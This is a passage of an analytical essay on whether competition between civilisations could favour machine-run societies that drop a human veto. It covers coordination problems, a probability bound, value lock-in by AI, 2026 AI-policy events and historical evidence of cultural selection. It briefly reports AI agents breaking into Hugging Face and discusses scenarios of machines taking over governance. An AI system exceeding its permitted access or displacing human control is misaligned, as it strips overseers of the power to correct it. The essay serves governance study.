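The second condition is coordination strong enough to restrain competitors without a government above them. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have done something similar globally by limiting CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

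Alanya was an easy case in some respects, because a cheat had to take another fisher's spot in plain view, and nobody could use one day's extra catch to take over the whole coast. Civilisations that agreed to limit their use of machines would find cheating easier to hide and would gain more from it.

Assadi uses the political scientist James Fearon's account of war to explain the difficulty. War is destructive, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, a war would do each of them damage worth 10, and the first state would have a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. Any settlement that gives the first state territory worth between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

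Private information can prevent such a bargain. If the first state has secret weapons that raise its chance of winning to 90%, it will want at least 80, while its rival, which still assumes the chance is 60%, will offer at most 70. The first state may be unable to prove its strength without losing the advantage. For example, the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without revealing how to destroy them.

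States can also fail to reach a deal because they can't commit to keeping it. Even if both accept the figure of 60%, the first state will be stronger once it holds most of the territory, and it may then demand the rest. The second state can foresee this and might prefer to fight now. A treaty to preserve the human veto would face the same problem if one party could gain a decisive lead by abandoning the veto during a crisis.

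Technology might help with both problems. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors would let leaders show their resolve. States could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty. They could also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement on the states that built them.

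But the same skills are useful for cheating. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads and tried to hide a flaw in it from expert judges. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could have claimed credit for dismantling fakes. Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems would coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code, as some writers expect, because systems built like today's might understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains.

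Rivals might also come to want similar things, or at least have less reason to fight. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so growing wealth could make war less attractive. Assadi points out that this diminishing value of wealth is a fact about present human psychology and might not last. It might not apply to machine-run civilisations, because a machine instructed to maximise output could give the billionth unit as much weight as the first.

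There may be little time to negotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some agreements, such as those to share power after human-level AI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly accelerates research. It gives the example of the last century happening ten times as fast, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Faster machines could help draft a treaty, but people would still need time to decide whether to trust it.

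### Defence strong enough to ignore rivals

The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let each society live as it liked without needing the others to agree. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible precedent. While farmers were taking over most of the mainland's good soil, the islanders remained hunter-gatherers, because farming peoples did not yet have ships that could reach them.

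Distance and the limits of other people's technology protected the islanders, so they could not make that protection last. A human-centred civilisation that relied on its defences would face the same risk if its rivals were better at inventing weapons. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour attack or defence, though distances in space might help the defender.

Some writers suggest that groups with uncompetitive values could compete as hard as anyone until defence became strong enough, and only then live as they wished. The group would have to put off what it wanted, perhaps for many generations. Its values would also have to survive the wait, and Assadi himself says that competition can change what people want. The plan is particularly doubtful for the human veto, because a civilisation that gave up the veto to get through a dangerous period might be unable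 to take it back.

Strong defences also do not prevent voluntary imitation. A country that could not be conquered might still hand its decisions to machines because its citizens admired the results in a neighbouring country. And even if a country kept its territory, its share of the world's resources could shrink if its neighbours were free to claim everything that nobody yet owned.

### A lower bound on the probability

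Assadi combines the three conditions into a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts these three probabilities at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 should think an evolutionary future at least 25% likely, since their product is 0.252. These figures are not pessimistic, since they imply a 30% chance of a world government and a 40% chance of each remaining safeguard if the earlier ones fail.

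| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

To get below 1% with three equal probabilities, each must be less than about 0.215, so one must be over 78% confident in every safeguard, even if the earlier ones have failed. If the last two probabilities stay at 0.6, one must be more than 97% sure of a world government. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility needs a specific set of confident beliefs about the future.

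The second and third probabilities are conditional because the safeguards could fail for a common reason, such as technology that makes deception easy. A world that had failed to form a government would then probably be worse than average at keeping treaties too, so multiplying estimates that ignored this dependence would give a bound that was too low.

The formula also assumes that humanity survives and that uncontrolled AI does not seize power first. If there is a 20% chance that at least one of these assumptions is false, the 25% falls to about 20%.

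A more questionable assumption is that an evolutionary future is certain when all three safeguards are missing. Assadi states this outright when he derives the bound, although his abstract says only that it is difficult to see how else such a future could be prevented. There are some other possibilities. Competition might happen to favour a world that most people would have chosen anyway. It might also be too weak to determine much, if civilisations copy one another quickly or if luck decides which of them survive. If these possibilities together have a probability of q when the safeguards fail, the estimate becomes:

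0.252 × (1 − q)

With q at 0.3, the result is about 18%. It falls below 1% only if q is above 0.96, so extra escape routes weaken the bound without making it negligible. The bound could also be raised, because a world government might collapse after a few centuries, or last but never use its power to restrain competition.

The 25% is not an estimate of how likely machines are to take charge. If the human veto carried no competitive disadvantage, competition could produce a world that nobody wanted and still leave people able to overturn the machines' decisions. Even without competitive pressure, a world government could let machines rule.

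### Fixing values with machines

Advanced AI might make world government far more durable. Assadi cites *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on how a civilisation could keep its values from changing. "Lock-in" means that a feature of the world becomes very likely to last for an extremely long time.

Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Written constitutions only partly prevent this, since writers can't put everything they mean into words and later readers interpret the text differently. AI systems need not age. They could store a detailed account of a society's values, use error-correcting codes to keep it intact, and hold copies in many places in case of attack. If a system's goals drifted anyway, its operators could restore an earlier version. Such systems could also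 enforce laws or treaties, which would help with the commitment problem.

Assadi would count the result as humanity choosing its future, as long as some group of people had chosen the machines' goals. But if those machines made the main decisions and later generations could not overturn them, the civilisation would be machine-run. Lock-in could therefore end competition between civilisations and still produce the machine rule that many people hoped to avoid by ending it. To keep people in charge, the founders would have to lock in later generations' right to change the system, and one of those generations could use that right to restart the competition.

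The other danger is tyranny, and Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state would be unusually stable because nobody could point to a better life elsewhere. Such a state could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Robin Hanson has suggested that a government without competitors might decay, much as old firms and legal systems do.

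These objections partly conflict, because a world government could hardly be both permanently tyrannical and short-lived. But the measures that would make it last, such as incorruptible enforcers and leaders who never die, would also make a bad one much harder to remove. Assadi suggests that strong coordination may be a more promising aim. It would leave several powers in place, and people in one country could still see how others lived.

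### Attempts at restraint in 2026

The events of 2026 are a small test of these ideas. They involve companies and states over a few months rather than civilisations over centuries, but the obstacles are similar.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition deterred every company and country from slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought that this distinction helped to attract signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one count, the signatories were about 4% of the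 staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they included several chief scientists and company founders. Elon Musk's AI company was notably absent.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would do better to keep racing whether or not the others slowed down. That may be too pessimistic, because the signatories' concern suggests that some companies would rather slow down if they could be sure the others would too. Those companies would mainly need reliable inspection, which is easier to arrange than punishment. Companies that expected to win might still prefer to race.

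AI companies have sometimes slowed down despite competing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Governments have also intervened. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged its abilities too similar to those of the Anthropic models. Within one country, a government with a monopoly on force can restrain competing firms much as Assadi's first condition describes, but this leaves competition between countries.

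Fear of that competition shaped the response in Washington. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to go ahead and slow down without waiting for permission. Sacks's reply ignores the problem the letter describes, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

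In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. Restraint in only one country can put it at a disadvantage. For example, if the wait added a full 90 days to development time and a foreign rival did not wait, the rival would gain 90 days with each generation of models.

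Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes his earlier objection to a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill counted a model as "frontier" if its training computation exceeded a set threshold, and Sacks warned that this would eventually cover much smaller firms. A leading company's motive for wanting limits is private information. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is afraid or expects the limits to hurt its competitors more. The rules could reduce the danger even if Sacks is right about the motive, but the suspicion makes them harder to pass.

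*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Stricter proposals face a version of the tyranny objection. When two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September, *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026) objected that the bill envisaged comprehensive government control of advanced computing.

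Domestic law can't settle the rivalry between the United States and China, whose presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes that President Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

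Even a written promise to keep people involved would be weaker than a human veto. An officer with five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little chance of overturning it. Inspectors would also struggle to check the promise, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval can look identical to one that doesn't. They might need access to the weapon's software, which neither side would want to reveal.

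Restraint also requires agreement about what to prevent, and AI companies disagreed about this in public later that month. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The heads of AI at Meta and OpenAI, Alexandr Wang and Sam Altman, publicly supported keeping people in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car.

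That distinction is clear for a car but less so for a ministry, where thousands of delegated tasks can add up to a policy. The dispute also shows a limit of Assadi's three conditions, which protect people only from outcomes they do not want. If the leading powers came to believe that machines would govern better, they could hand over authority by mutual consent, and the result would not be an evolutionary future.

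## How strongly societies have been selected in the past

If competition will one day favour machine-run civilisations, it has probably changed how societies organise themselves in the past. History gives some evidence of how quickly this happened, and of whether the losers disappeared (replacement) or copied the winners (conversion).

### The spread of farming

Farming spread across most of the world even though it seems to have made people less healthy. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak et al., 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights that their DNA predicted. Early farmers were roughly four centimetres shorter than expected, relative to the foragers before them, which suggests poor food or frequent illness in childhood. Skeletons are an imperfect guide to health, because surviving years of hunger marks a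 child's bones but dying quickly of an infection does not. But bones and teeth from many other regions also suggest that health declined.

Farmers prevailed over foragers because they became more numerous. A field can feed far more people than the same area of forest, and women who live in one place can have children at shorter intervals than women who carry them from camp to camp. Shin and colleagues note that farming villages arose independently in about a dozen regions, and that population grew rapidly in many of them. Foragers who planted crops to get through bad years may have found it hard to go back, since after a few generations there were too many people to feed by hunting and gathering.

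Ancient DNA shows that both replacement and conversion took place. In *Genomic insights into the origin of farming in the ancient Near East* (2016), Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues found that the first farmers of the Levant differed sharply from those of the Zagros mountains in Iran, and that each group descended largely from local foragers. Farming therefore began with conversion. It arrived in Europe mainly with migrants from Anatolia, whose descendants spread north and west at about a kilometre a year and reached Britain around 4000 BCE. In *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (2019), Selina Brace and colleagues found that the first British farmers had almost no ancestry from local foragers. In central Europe and Spain, forager ancestry was low at first but rose over later centuries, so farming communities must have absorbed foragers surviving nearby.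 According to Luciana Simões and colleagues (2023), migrants from Iberia introduced farming to north-west Africa, and local foragers soon took it up.

DNA can't show how Britain's foragers disappeared. If ten farmers arrived for every forager and the two groups married freely, foragers would contribute only 9% of the later population's ancestry, even if they had all taken up farming and nobody had killed or displaced them. Invaders who nearly wiped them out could leave a similar genetic trace. The foragers' actual share in Britain was lower still, so peaceful absorption is an unlikely explanation unless farmers outnumbered foragers by much more than ten to one.

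Farming is good evidence that competition can spread a way of life that is worse for the people who live it. It also shows how slow the process can be, because farming took about 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain even though it often supported ten times as many people on the same land.

### Clan warfare in New Guinea

Nobody knows how many foraging bands died out when farmers arrived. The evidence is better for New Guinea, where anthropologists recorded wars between clans in the twentieth century. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used these records to estimate how often groups died out in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* Peter Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that their estimates ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% of groups per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans died out in each generation,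 and by one estimate 35% of men died from war.

Soltis and colleagues concluded that a trait which helped groups survive would need roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that only clans without the trait die out, and that the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. If a clan without the trait has a probability e of dying out in each generation, the ratio of clans with the trait to clans without it multiplies every generation by:

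1 / (1 − e)

For the trait to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, this ratio has to grow 81-fold.

| Extinction rate per generation (e) | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | 272 | 6,800 |
| 16.7% (median) | 24 | 600 |
| 31.3% (highest) | 12 | 290 |

The calculation overstates the effect of selection, because clans also die out through bad luck or for reasons unrelated to the trait. If the trait removed only a fifth of the risk, the spread would take about 2,800 years at the median rate.

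When a clan was defeated and went extinct, its members seldom all died. Most scattered and joined other clans in which they had relatives, so the clan was replaced but most of its people were converted.

Turchin also argues that New Guinea's many wars never produced a large state because they took place on too small a scale. The island has more than 1,000 languages, and clans mostly fought others within their own language group. When one clan destroyed another much like it, the island's mix of customs hardly changed. Mountains and dense forest kept wars local, so whole language groups rarely died out. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a few peoples spread across thousands of kilometres and their languages replaced those of others.

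Frequent violence therefore leads to strong selection only if the groups that fight differ in the trait in question. Rival powers that all relied on similar machines might differ very little.

### Warfare and the growth of states

Large states need institutions, such as a professional civil service, that are costly for the communities that support them. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, proposed that war spread these institutions, and tested the idea with a simulation:

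1. A grid divides Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 km across, and each square with farming begins as an independent state.
2. Each community can have several "ultrasocial" traits, such as trust in people from other ethnic groups. Communities occasionally gain one of these traits, but lose them much more easily.
3. States attack their neighbours. A state is more likely to win if it is large and its communities have many ultrasocial traits.
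4. A conquered square may take on the winner's traits. This becomes more likely as chariots, cavalry and other military technology spread outwards from the steppe, and is less likely in mountains.

Turchin and colleagues compared their simulation's results with maps of all states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres at 100-year intervals between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states existed. When they left out the spread of military technology, it explained only 16%.

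The model's fourth step represents both replacement, in which conquerors kill or expel a population, and conversion, in which they impose their religion or language on it, so the model's success can't show which was more common.

In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, James Bennett (2022) points out that the simulation also applies military pressure along the whole steppe from 1500 BCE, which is historically wrong. It produces thousands of tiny, short-lived states that never existed, and it misses the sharp growth of the largest states after 600 BCE.

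Bennett's own model has no ultrasocial traits. His states expand until distance or a strong rival stops them, their warrior class keeps growing, and civil war eventually splits them. An earlier version, in which all states were equally competent, explained 60% of the variation, but it also failed to produce several of the largest empires. If a model with equally competent states can produce nearly as good a map, then a good map is weak evidence that war selected for better institutions.

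Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used statistics instead of simulation to study 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. Their data came from Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information. They measured each society's scale (its population, territory and largest settlement), the number of levels in its hierarchies, and the sophistication of its government. They then tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes to see which best predicted these three measures a century later.

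The combination of iron weapons and cavalry was by far the strongest predictor. Farming productivity, how long a region had farmed and the general sophistication of military technology also helped. Irrigation, markets, money, class divisions and belief in moralising gods had no consistent effect.

Iron and cavalry together are estimated to have made a society about twice as large within a century of their arrival as it would otherwise have been (an increase of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a tenfold increase). The first empires of around 3 million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry. The largest empires then stayed near that size for almost two thousand years, until gunpowder made larger ones possible. Military competition seems to have reshaped societies in bursts after major inventions, with long periods of little change in between.

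Of the 17 possible causes, the closest to machine-based cognition was how well a society could store and communicate information. Its effect was weak and not statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Shin and colleagues' finding that societies improved their information processing before a second period of growth. The two results are compatible if armies won territory and good records helped governments keep it. Turchin and colleagues similarly suggest that factors such as infrastructure and money sustained growth that war and farming had started.

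Large states might have caused military progress instead of the other way round. Turchin and colleagues reply that mounted warfare was invented only once, by stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas, and that empires such as China adopted it later. *Rise of the war machines*, another study based on Seshat, supports them, finding that a state's population, territory and quality of government did little to predict its military technology.

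The data are a more serious worry. In 2019, several of the same researchers used Seshat to argue that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 61% of the data points on these beliefs were missing, mostly for smaller populations. LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* explains that the original researchers had treated the missing values as evidence that people did not hold the beliefs. According to Retraction Watch, they accepted that their findings were less robust than they had claimed and retracted the paper. They later published a corrected analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and maintain that the main findings have not changed significantly.

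The 2022 study avoids this mistake by filling gaps with several sets of plausible estimates to check how much the results depended on the missing values. But such estimates are least reliable where records are thin, and societies that rivals destroyed early probably left the thinnest records.

There are few independent checks. Six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity covered by *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* use Seshat. In *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) found that large societies were more common near the steppe and in places with a long history of farming, but the same four researchers built the 2013 simulation.

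Even if the result is right, it does not distinguish replacement from conversion. A society could have grown after the arrival of cavalry because it absorbed its neighbours or because it reorganised out of fear of them. Planning did not always succeed. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* describes many societies that shrank because they failed to develop the institutions they needed to control larger areas, although increases in complexity have been more common than decreases.

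### The decline of state death

Records of state deaths are better for the modern period. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She lists 207 states between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 died, about 50 of them violently. Nearly all the violent deaths happened by 1945, about one every three years.

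Since 1945, conquest has almost never removed a state permanently. North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 is the clearest exception. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but held it for only about seven months. Meanwhile, the number of states has grown. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193.

Even before 1945, states often died for reasons that had little to do with their institutions. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die because each rival feared the other would take them. A well-governed country between two great powers could disappear while a badly governed one on a remote island survived. Selection on institutions is weaker when survival depends so much on location.

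Fazal attributes the change after 1945 largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported. Powerful states still overthrow foreign governments, but they usually don't abolish the state itself. Losing a war can therefore change a country's institutions even if the state survives. For example, American officials drafted Japan's 1947 constitution, which changed how Japan made decisions.

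The norm against conquest may not last. In a 2022 essay, *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal argued that the norm's future depended heavily on the outcome of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Changing in order to survive

Competition can strongly shape societies even when few states die, because governments may change course to avoid defeat. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe agrees with many scholars of technology that people can often choose whether to build a particular device and how to use it over a few years, but he argues that competition leaves whole societies with much less choice over long periods. He calls this view "military-economic adaptationism". People may try all sorts of technologies and institutions, but those that leave a society much weaker or poorer than its rivals tend not to last, because either a rival defeats the society or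 its leaders see the danger and adapt.

On this view, competition matters most when rivals pose a serious threat and a technology makes a large difference to wealth or military power. Otherwise, societies can keep arrangements they prefer for other reasons.

Japan's history illustrates both situations. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, ended a long period of civil war in the early seventeenth century and restricted contact with foreigners. Without serious rivals, Japan made little progress in firearms for the next two centuries. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin presented this as a deliberate rejection of guns. Later historians have found that Perrin exaggerated. The Japanese kept many guns but had little reason to improve them.

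The threat returned in 1853, when American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry entered the bay near present-day Tokyo and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japanese officials already knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War. In 1868, reformers overthrew the shogunate in the name of the Meiji emperor and began to copy the sources of Western power. They set up a national school system in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. They modelled their navy on Britain's and their army first on France's and later on Prussia's. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

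Japan survived and its population grew, so this was conversion, though fear of replacement was one of the main causes. Conversion also allowed Japan to replace others. In 1910 Japan annexed Korea, which had been slower to reform.

The reformers found that they had to change Japan's institutions as well as buy Western weapons. The country consisted of more than 250 domains, whose lords had their own soldiers and collected their own taxes. A national army needed national taxes and officials, so the government abolished the domains in 1871. The samurai, the hereditary warriors, then lost their stipends and the right to carry swords, and thousands died in a samurai rebellion in 1877. China bought modern ships in the same period but changed its institutions much less. It survived its defeat by Japan, but its dynasty fell in 1912.

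The human veto could disappear in a similar way. A government might want to adopt only its rivals' machines, then find that it could not use them effectively without abolishing the offices that could overrule the machines. But the comparison has an important limit, because Japan's reforms moved power from some people to others, who could still change course later.

Technology can also spread without making institutions alike. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, point out that societies with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions, because complex traditions form and decay slowly. Many countries could therefore use the same AI systems for a long time while differing in who makes the final decisions.

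### Hanson's cultural drift

Selection once had time to work because change was slow and there were many separate traditions. The economist Robin Hanson thinks both conditions have largely disappeared. He argues that selection between whole cultures has become too weak to correct their mistakes, and calls the result "cultural drift". *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave on the subject in 2024.

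Hanson compares cultures to species and thinks evolution between cultures has mattered more than evolution within them. He argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, whose elites now largely share a single world culture. War, famine and disease rarely destroy a culture any more. Norms also change quickly, often because activists campaign for changes that have little to do with whether a culture will last.

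He thinks fast change is harmful if nothing removes the mistakes. Only a tiny fraction of possible combinations of norms work well, so a culture that starts with a good one and changes at random will usually get worse, just as random edits to a working computer program usually damage it.

In *Culture-Oriented History*, Hanson ranks the causes of cultural change by how reliably they improve a culture's chances of survival. He ranks selection through war, famine, disease and differences in fertility highest, along with copying when people have good rules for deciding whom to copy. He considers the outcomes of particular conflicts mostly random. For example, he thinks chance played a large part in both Hitler's rise and Germany's defeat, so the huge cultural changes that followed the Second World War were largely random too.

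Hanson's view of conflict makes it harder to argue that selection favours machine rule. If chance decides most great wars, the winners' institutions may spread whether or not they contributed to victory. Chance matters even more when there are only a few large competitors, as in the earlier Moran model. Hanson's two claims about war, that it selects reliably and that its outcomes are mostly random, are compatible only if many small wars did the selecting in the past and a few large ones have mattered most in recent times.

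Hanson's main evidence of drift is falling fertility. More than half of all countries now have fewer than about 2.1 births per woman, the rate needed to maintain a population without immigration. Hanson expects world population to peak and then fall, and innovation to slow for several centuries. In the meantime, religious groups with high fertility, such as the Amish and Mennonites, would keep growing. There are about 400,000 Amish, and Hanson says such groups double every 20 years. At that rate, the Amish would reach 8 billion in a little under three centuries. Hanson accepts that this projection is naive.

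*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* replies that if liberal cultures died out and more fertile ones replaced them, selection would be working "as intended". Its author also dislikes this outcome but thinks Hanson's complaint comes from inside liberal culture and has little to do with evolution. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's claim that drift is a problem for humanity as a whole. It does not affect his claim that selection is currently weak, because differences in fertility take centuries to replace a culture, while its norms can change within a decade.

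Other critics object that cultures can improve without anyone dying out. Slavery lost support in many countries mainly because people changed their minds or their laws, and those countries survived. Hanson agrees that copying can improve a culture, but he worries that people often copy whoever has high status, even when the markers of status have become misleading. The disagreement is about how well people learn. They seem to learn quickly when results are obvious, as with a vaccine, and much less reliably when consequences take generations to appear, as with low fertility.

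*Cultural Evolution* (Galor, Klemp and Wainstock, 2026) gives some support to the critics. In its theory, migration and economic change leave people with traditions that do not suit their new conditions, and cultures adapt in response through what parents pass on, borrowing from other societies, and selection. The paper's evidence, which includes folklore, music and social attitudes, fits the theory's predictions about how cultures differ. But these differences built up over much of human history, so the evidence does not show that adaptation can keep pace with change today.

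Hanson may also overstate how uniform the world has become. China and the United States still have very different political systems, and the internet has produced communities with their own norms. The high-fertility groups may not remain separate for three centuries. They depend on the surrounding society for defence and much of their medicine, and some of their children leave. If machines could do researchers' work, innovation might continue even as the human population fell.

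### Selection and the spread of AI

AI has spread far too quickly for selection between civilisations to explain it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four years people in most countries were using similar systems. Even at the highest extinction rate in New Guinea, a useful trait would have taken almost three centuries to spread from 10% of clans to 90%. No country has disappeared because it lacked AI. People, firms and governments have adopted AI because they found it useful or saw others using it, so nearly all of the change so far has been conversion.

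Competition between firms has probably contributed more to selection than competition between states, because firms fail often and states rarely do. But a government could remove much of that pressure within its own borders by requiring every firm to keep human review of important decisions.

Fear of foreign rivals may still be speeding up adoption, as it did in Meiji Japan. Dafoe's mechanism can work without any society dying out if leaders believe that falling behind would be dangerous. They then act on the advantage they expect, which may differ from the real one. Japanese officials could see Perry's warships and knew what had happened to China. Nobody has yet seen a machine-run state defeat a human-centred one, so leaders could overestimate the benefits of machine rule and give up the human veto when competition did not require it.

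If Hanson is right about drift, such a mistake would also be hard to correct, because few independent societies would remain to show that another way worked better. Weak selection therefore makes machine rule less likely to prevail through competition, but it also makes a harmful form of machine rule more likely to last.

Selection could become stronger again if the norm against conquest collapsed, or if AI made some economies grow much faster than others and the slower ones could not copy them.

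## Whether selection would operate between the stars

Selection between societies on Earth is weak today partly because societies seldom reproduce and they quickly copy one another. Civilisations around different stars might reproduce more often and copy one another more slowly. Each new colony would be a clear case of reproduction, and colonies many light years apart could stay different for a long time. Our galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, which leaves room for a vast number of lineages. Lewontin's conditions might therefore hold better for civilisations among the stars than they ever have for societies on Earth.

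However, distance also weakens competition. A civilisation that needs centuries to reach its neighbour can't easily conquer it. Distance doesn't prevent copying either, because radio signals travel faster than ships. If a colony ten light years away invents a better machine, it can send the design in ten years, while a ship at a tenth of the speed of light would take a century. A less advanced civilisation might learn its rival's methods long before the rival arrived.

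Copying becomes much harder near a fast-moving frontier. Suppose someone sends a message from 1,000 light years behind the outermost colonies. If the frontier advances at 1% of the speed of light, the message catches up after about 1,010 years. At 90% it takes 10,000 years, and at 99% it takes 100,000. Settlers at a frontier this fast would be almost independent of everyone behind them.

### Hanson's colonisation frontier

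Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what selection would do to these settlers. In the model, space is a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which then launches seeds of its own. Hanson makes four main assumptions:

- Settlers want different things, pass their preferences on, and are free to act on them.
- Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it.
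- Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has the same technology.
- Settlement has continued for long enough, over enough generations, for selection to take full effect.

A lineage then advances at an average speed of:

w = x / (s + x/v)

Here x is the distance from one colony to the next, v is the speed of the seeds, and s is how long a colony grows before launching them. If colonies are 20 light years apart and seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, each flight takes 200 years. A lineage whose colonies grow for 400 years advances at 3.3% of the speed of light, and one whose colonies grow for 100 years advances at 6.7%. After 60,000 years, the faster lineage is 4,000 light years out and the slower one 2,000, so the slower one keeps arriving at oases that are already claimed.

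A colony can't leave too early, because seeds cost resources and most of them die on the way. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is:

G = R(s) / (C × A)

R(s) is the colony's resources after s years, C is the resources needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. If G were above 1 at the leading edge, some colonies could pull ahead by launching a little sooner or aiming a little further. If it were below 1, the lineage would die out. G therefore settles at exactly 1, and colonies at the edge use all their resources to keep up. A colony that used much of its resources for art, comfort or a lasting society would fall behind.

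In Hanson's original picture, settlers who fall behind hurry to catch up and leave little behind them. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) adds that a lineage could leave a few settlers at some oases with almost no loss of speed, and that these settlers could fill the surrounding region and defend it against latecomers. Selection would act only weakly against this, so Hanson thinks the behaviour of those who stayed might be "somewhat arbitrary".

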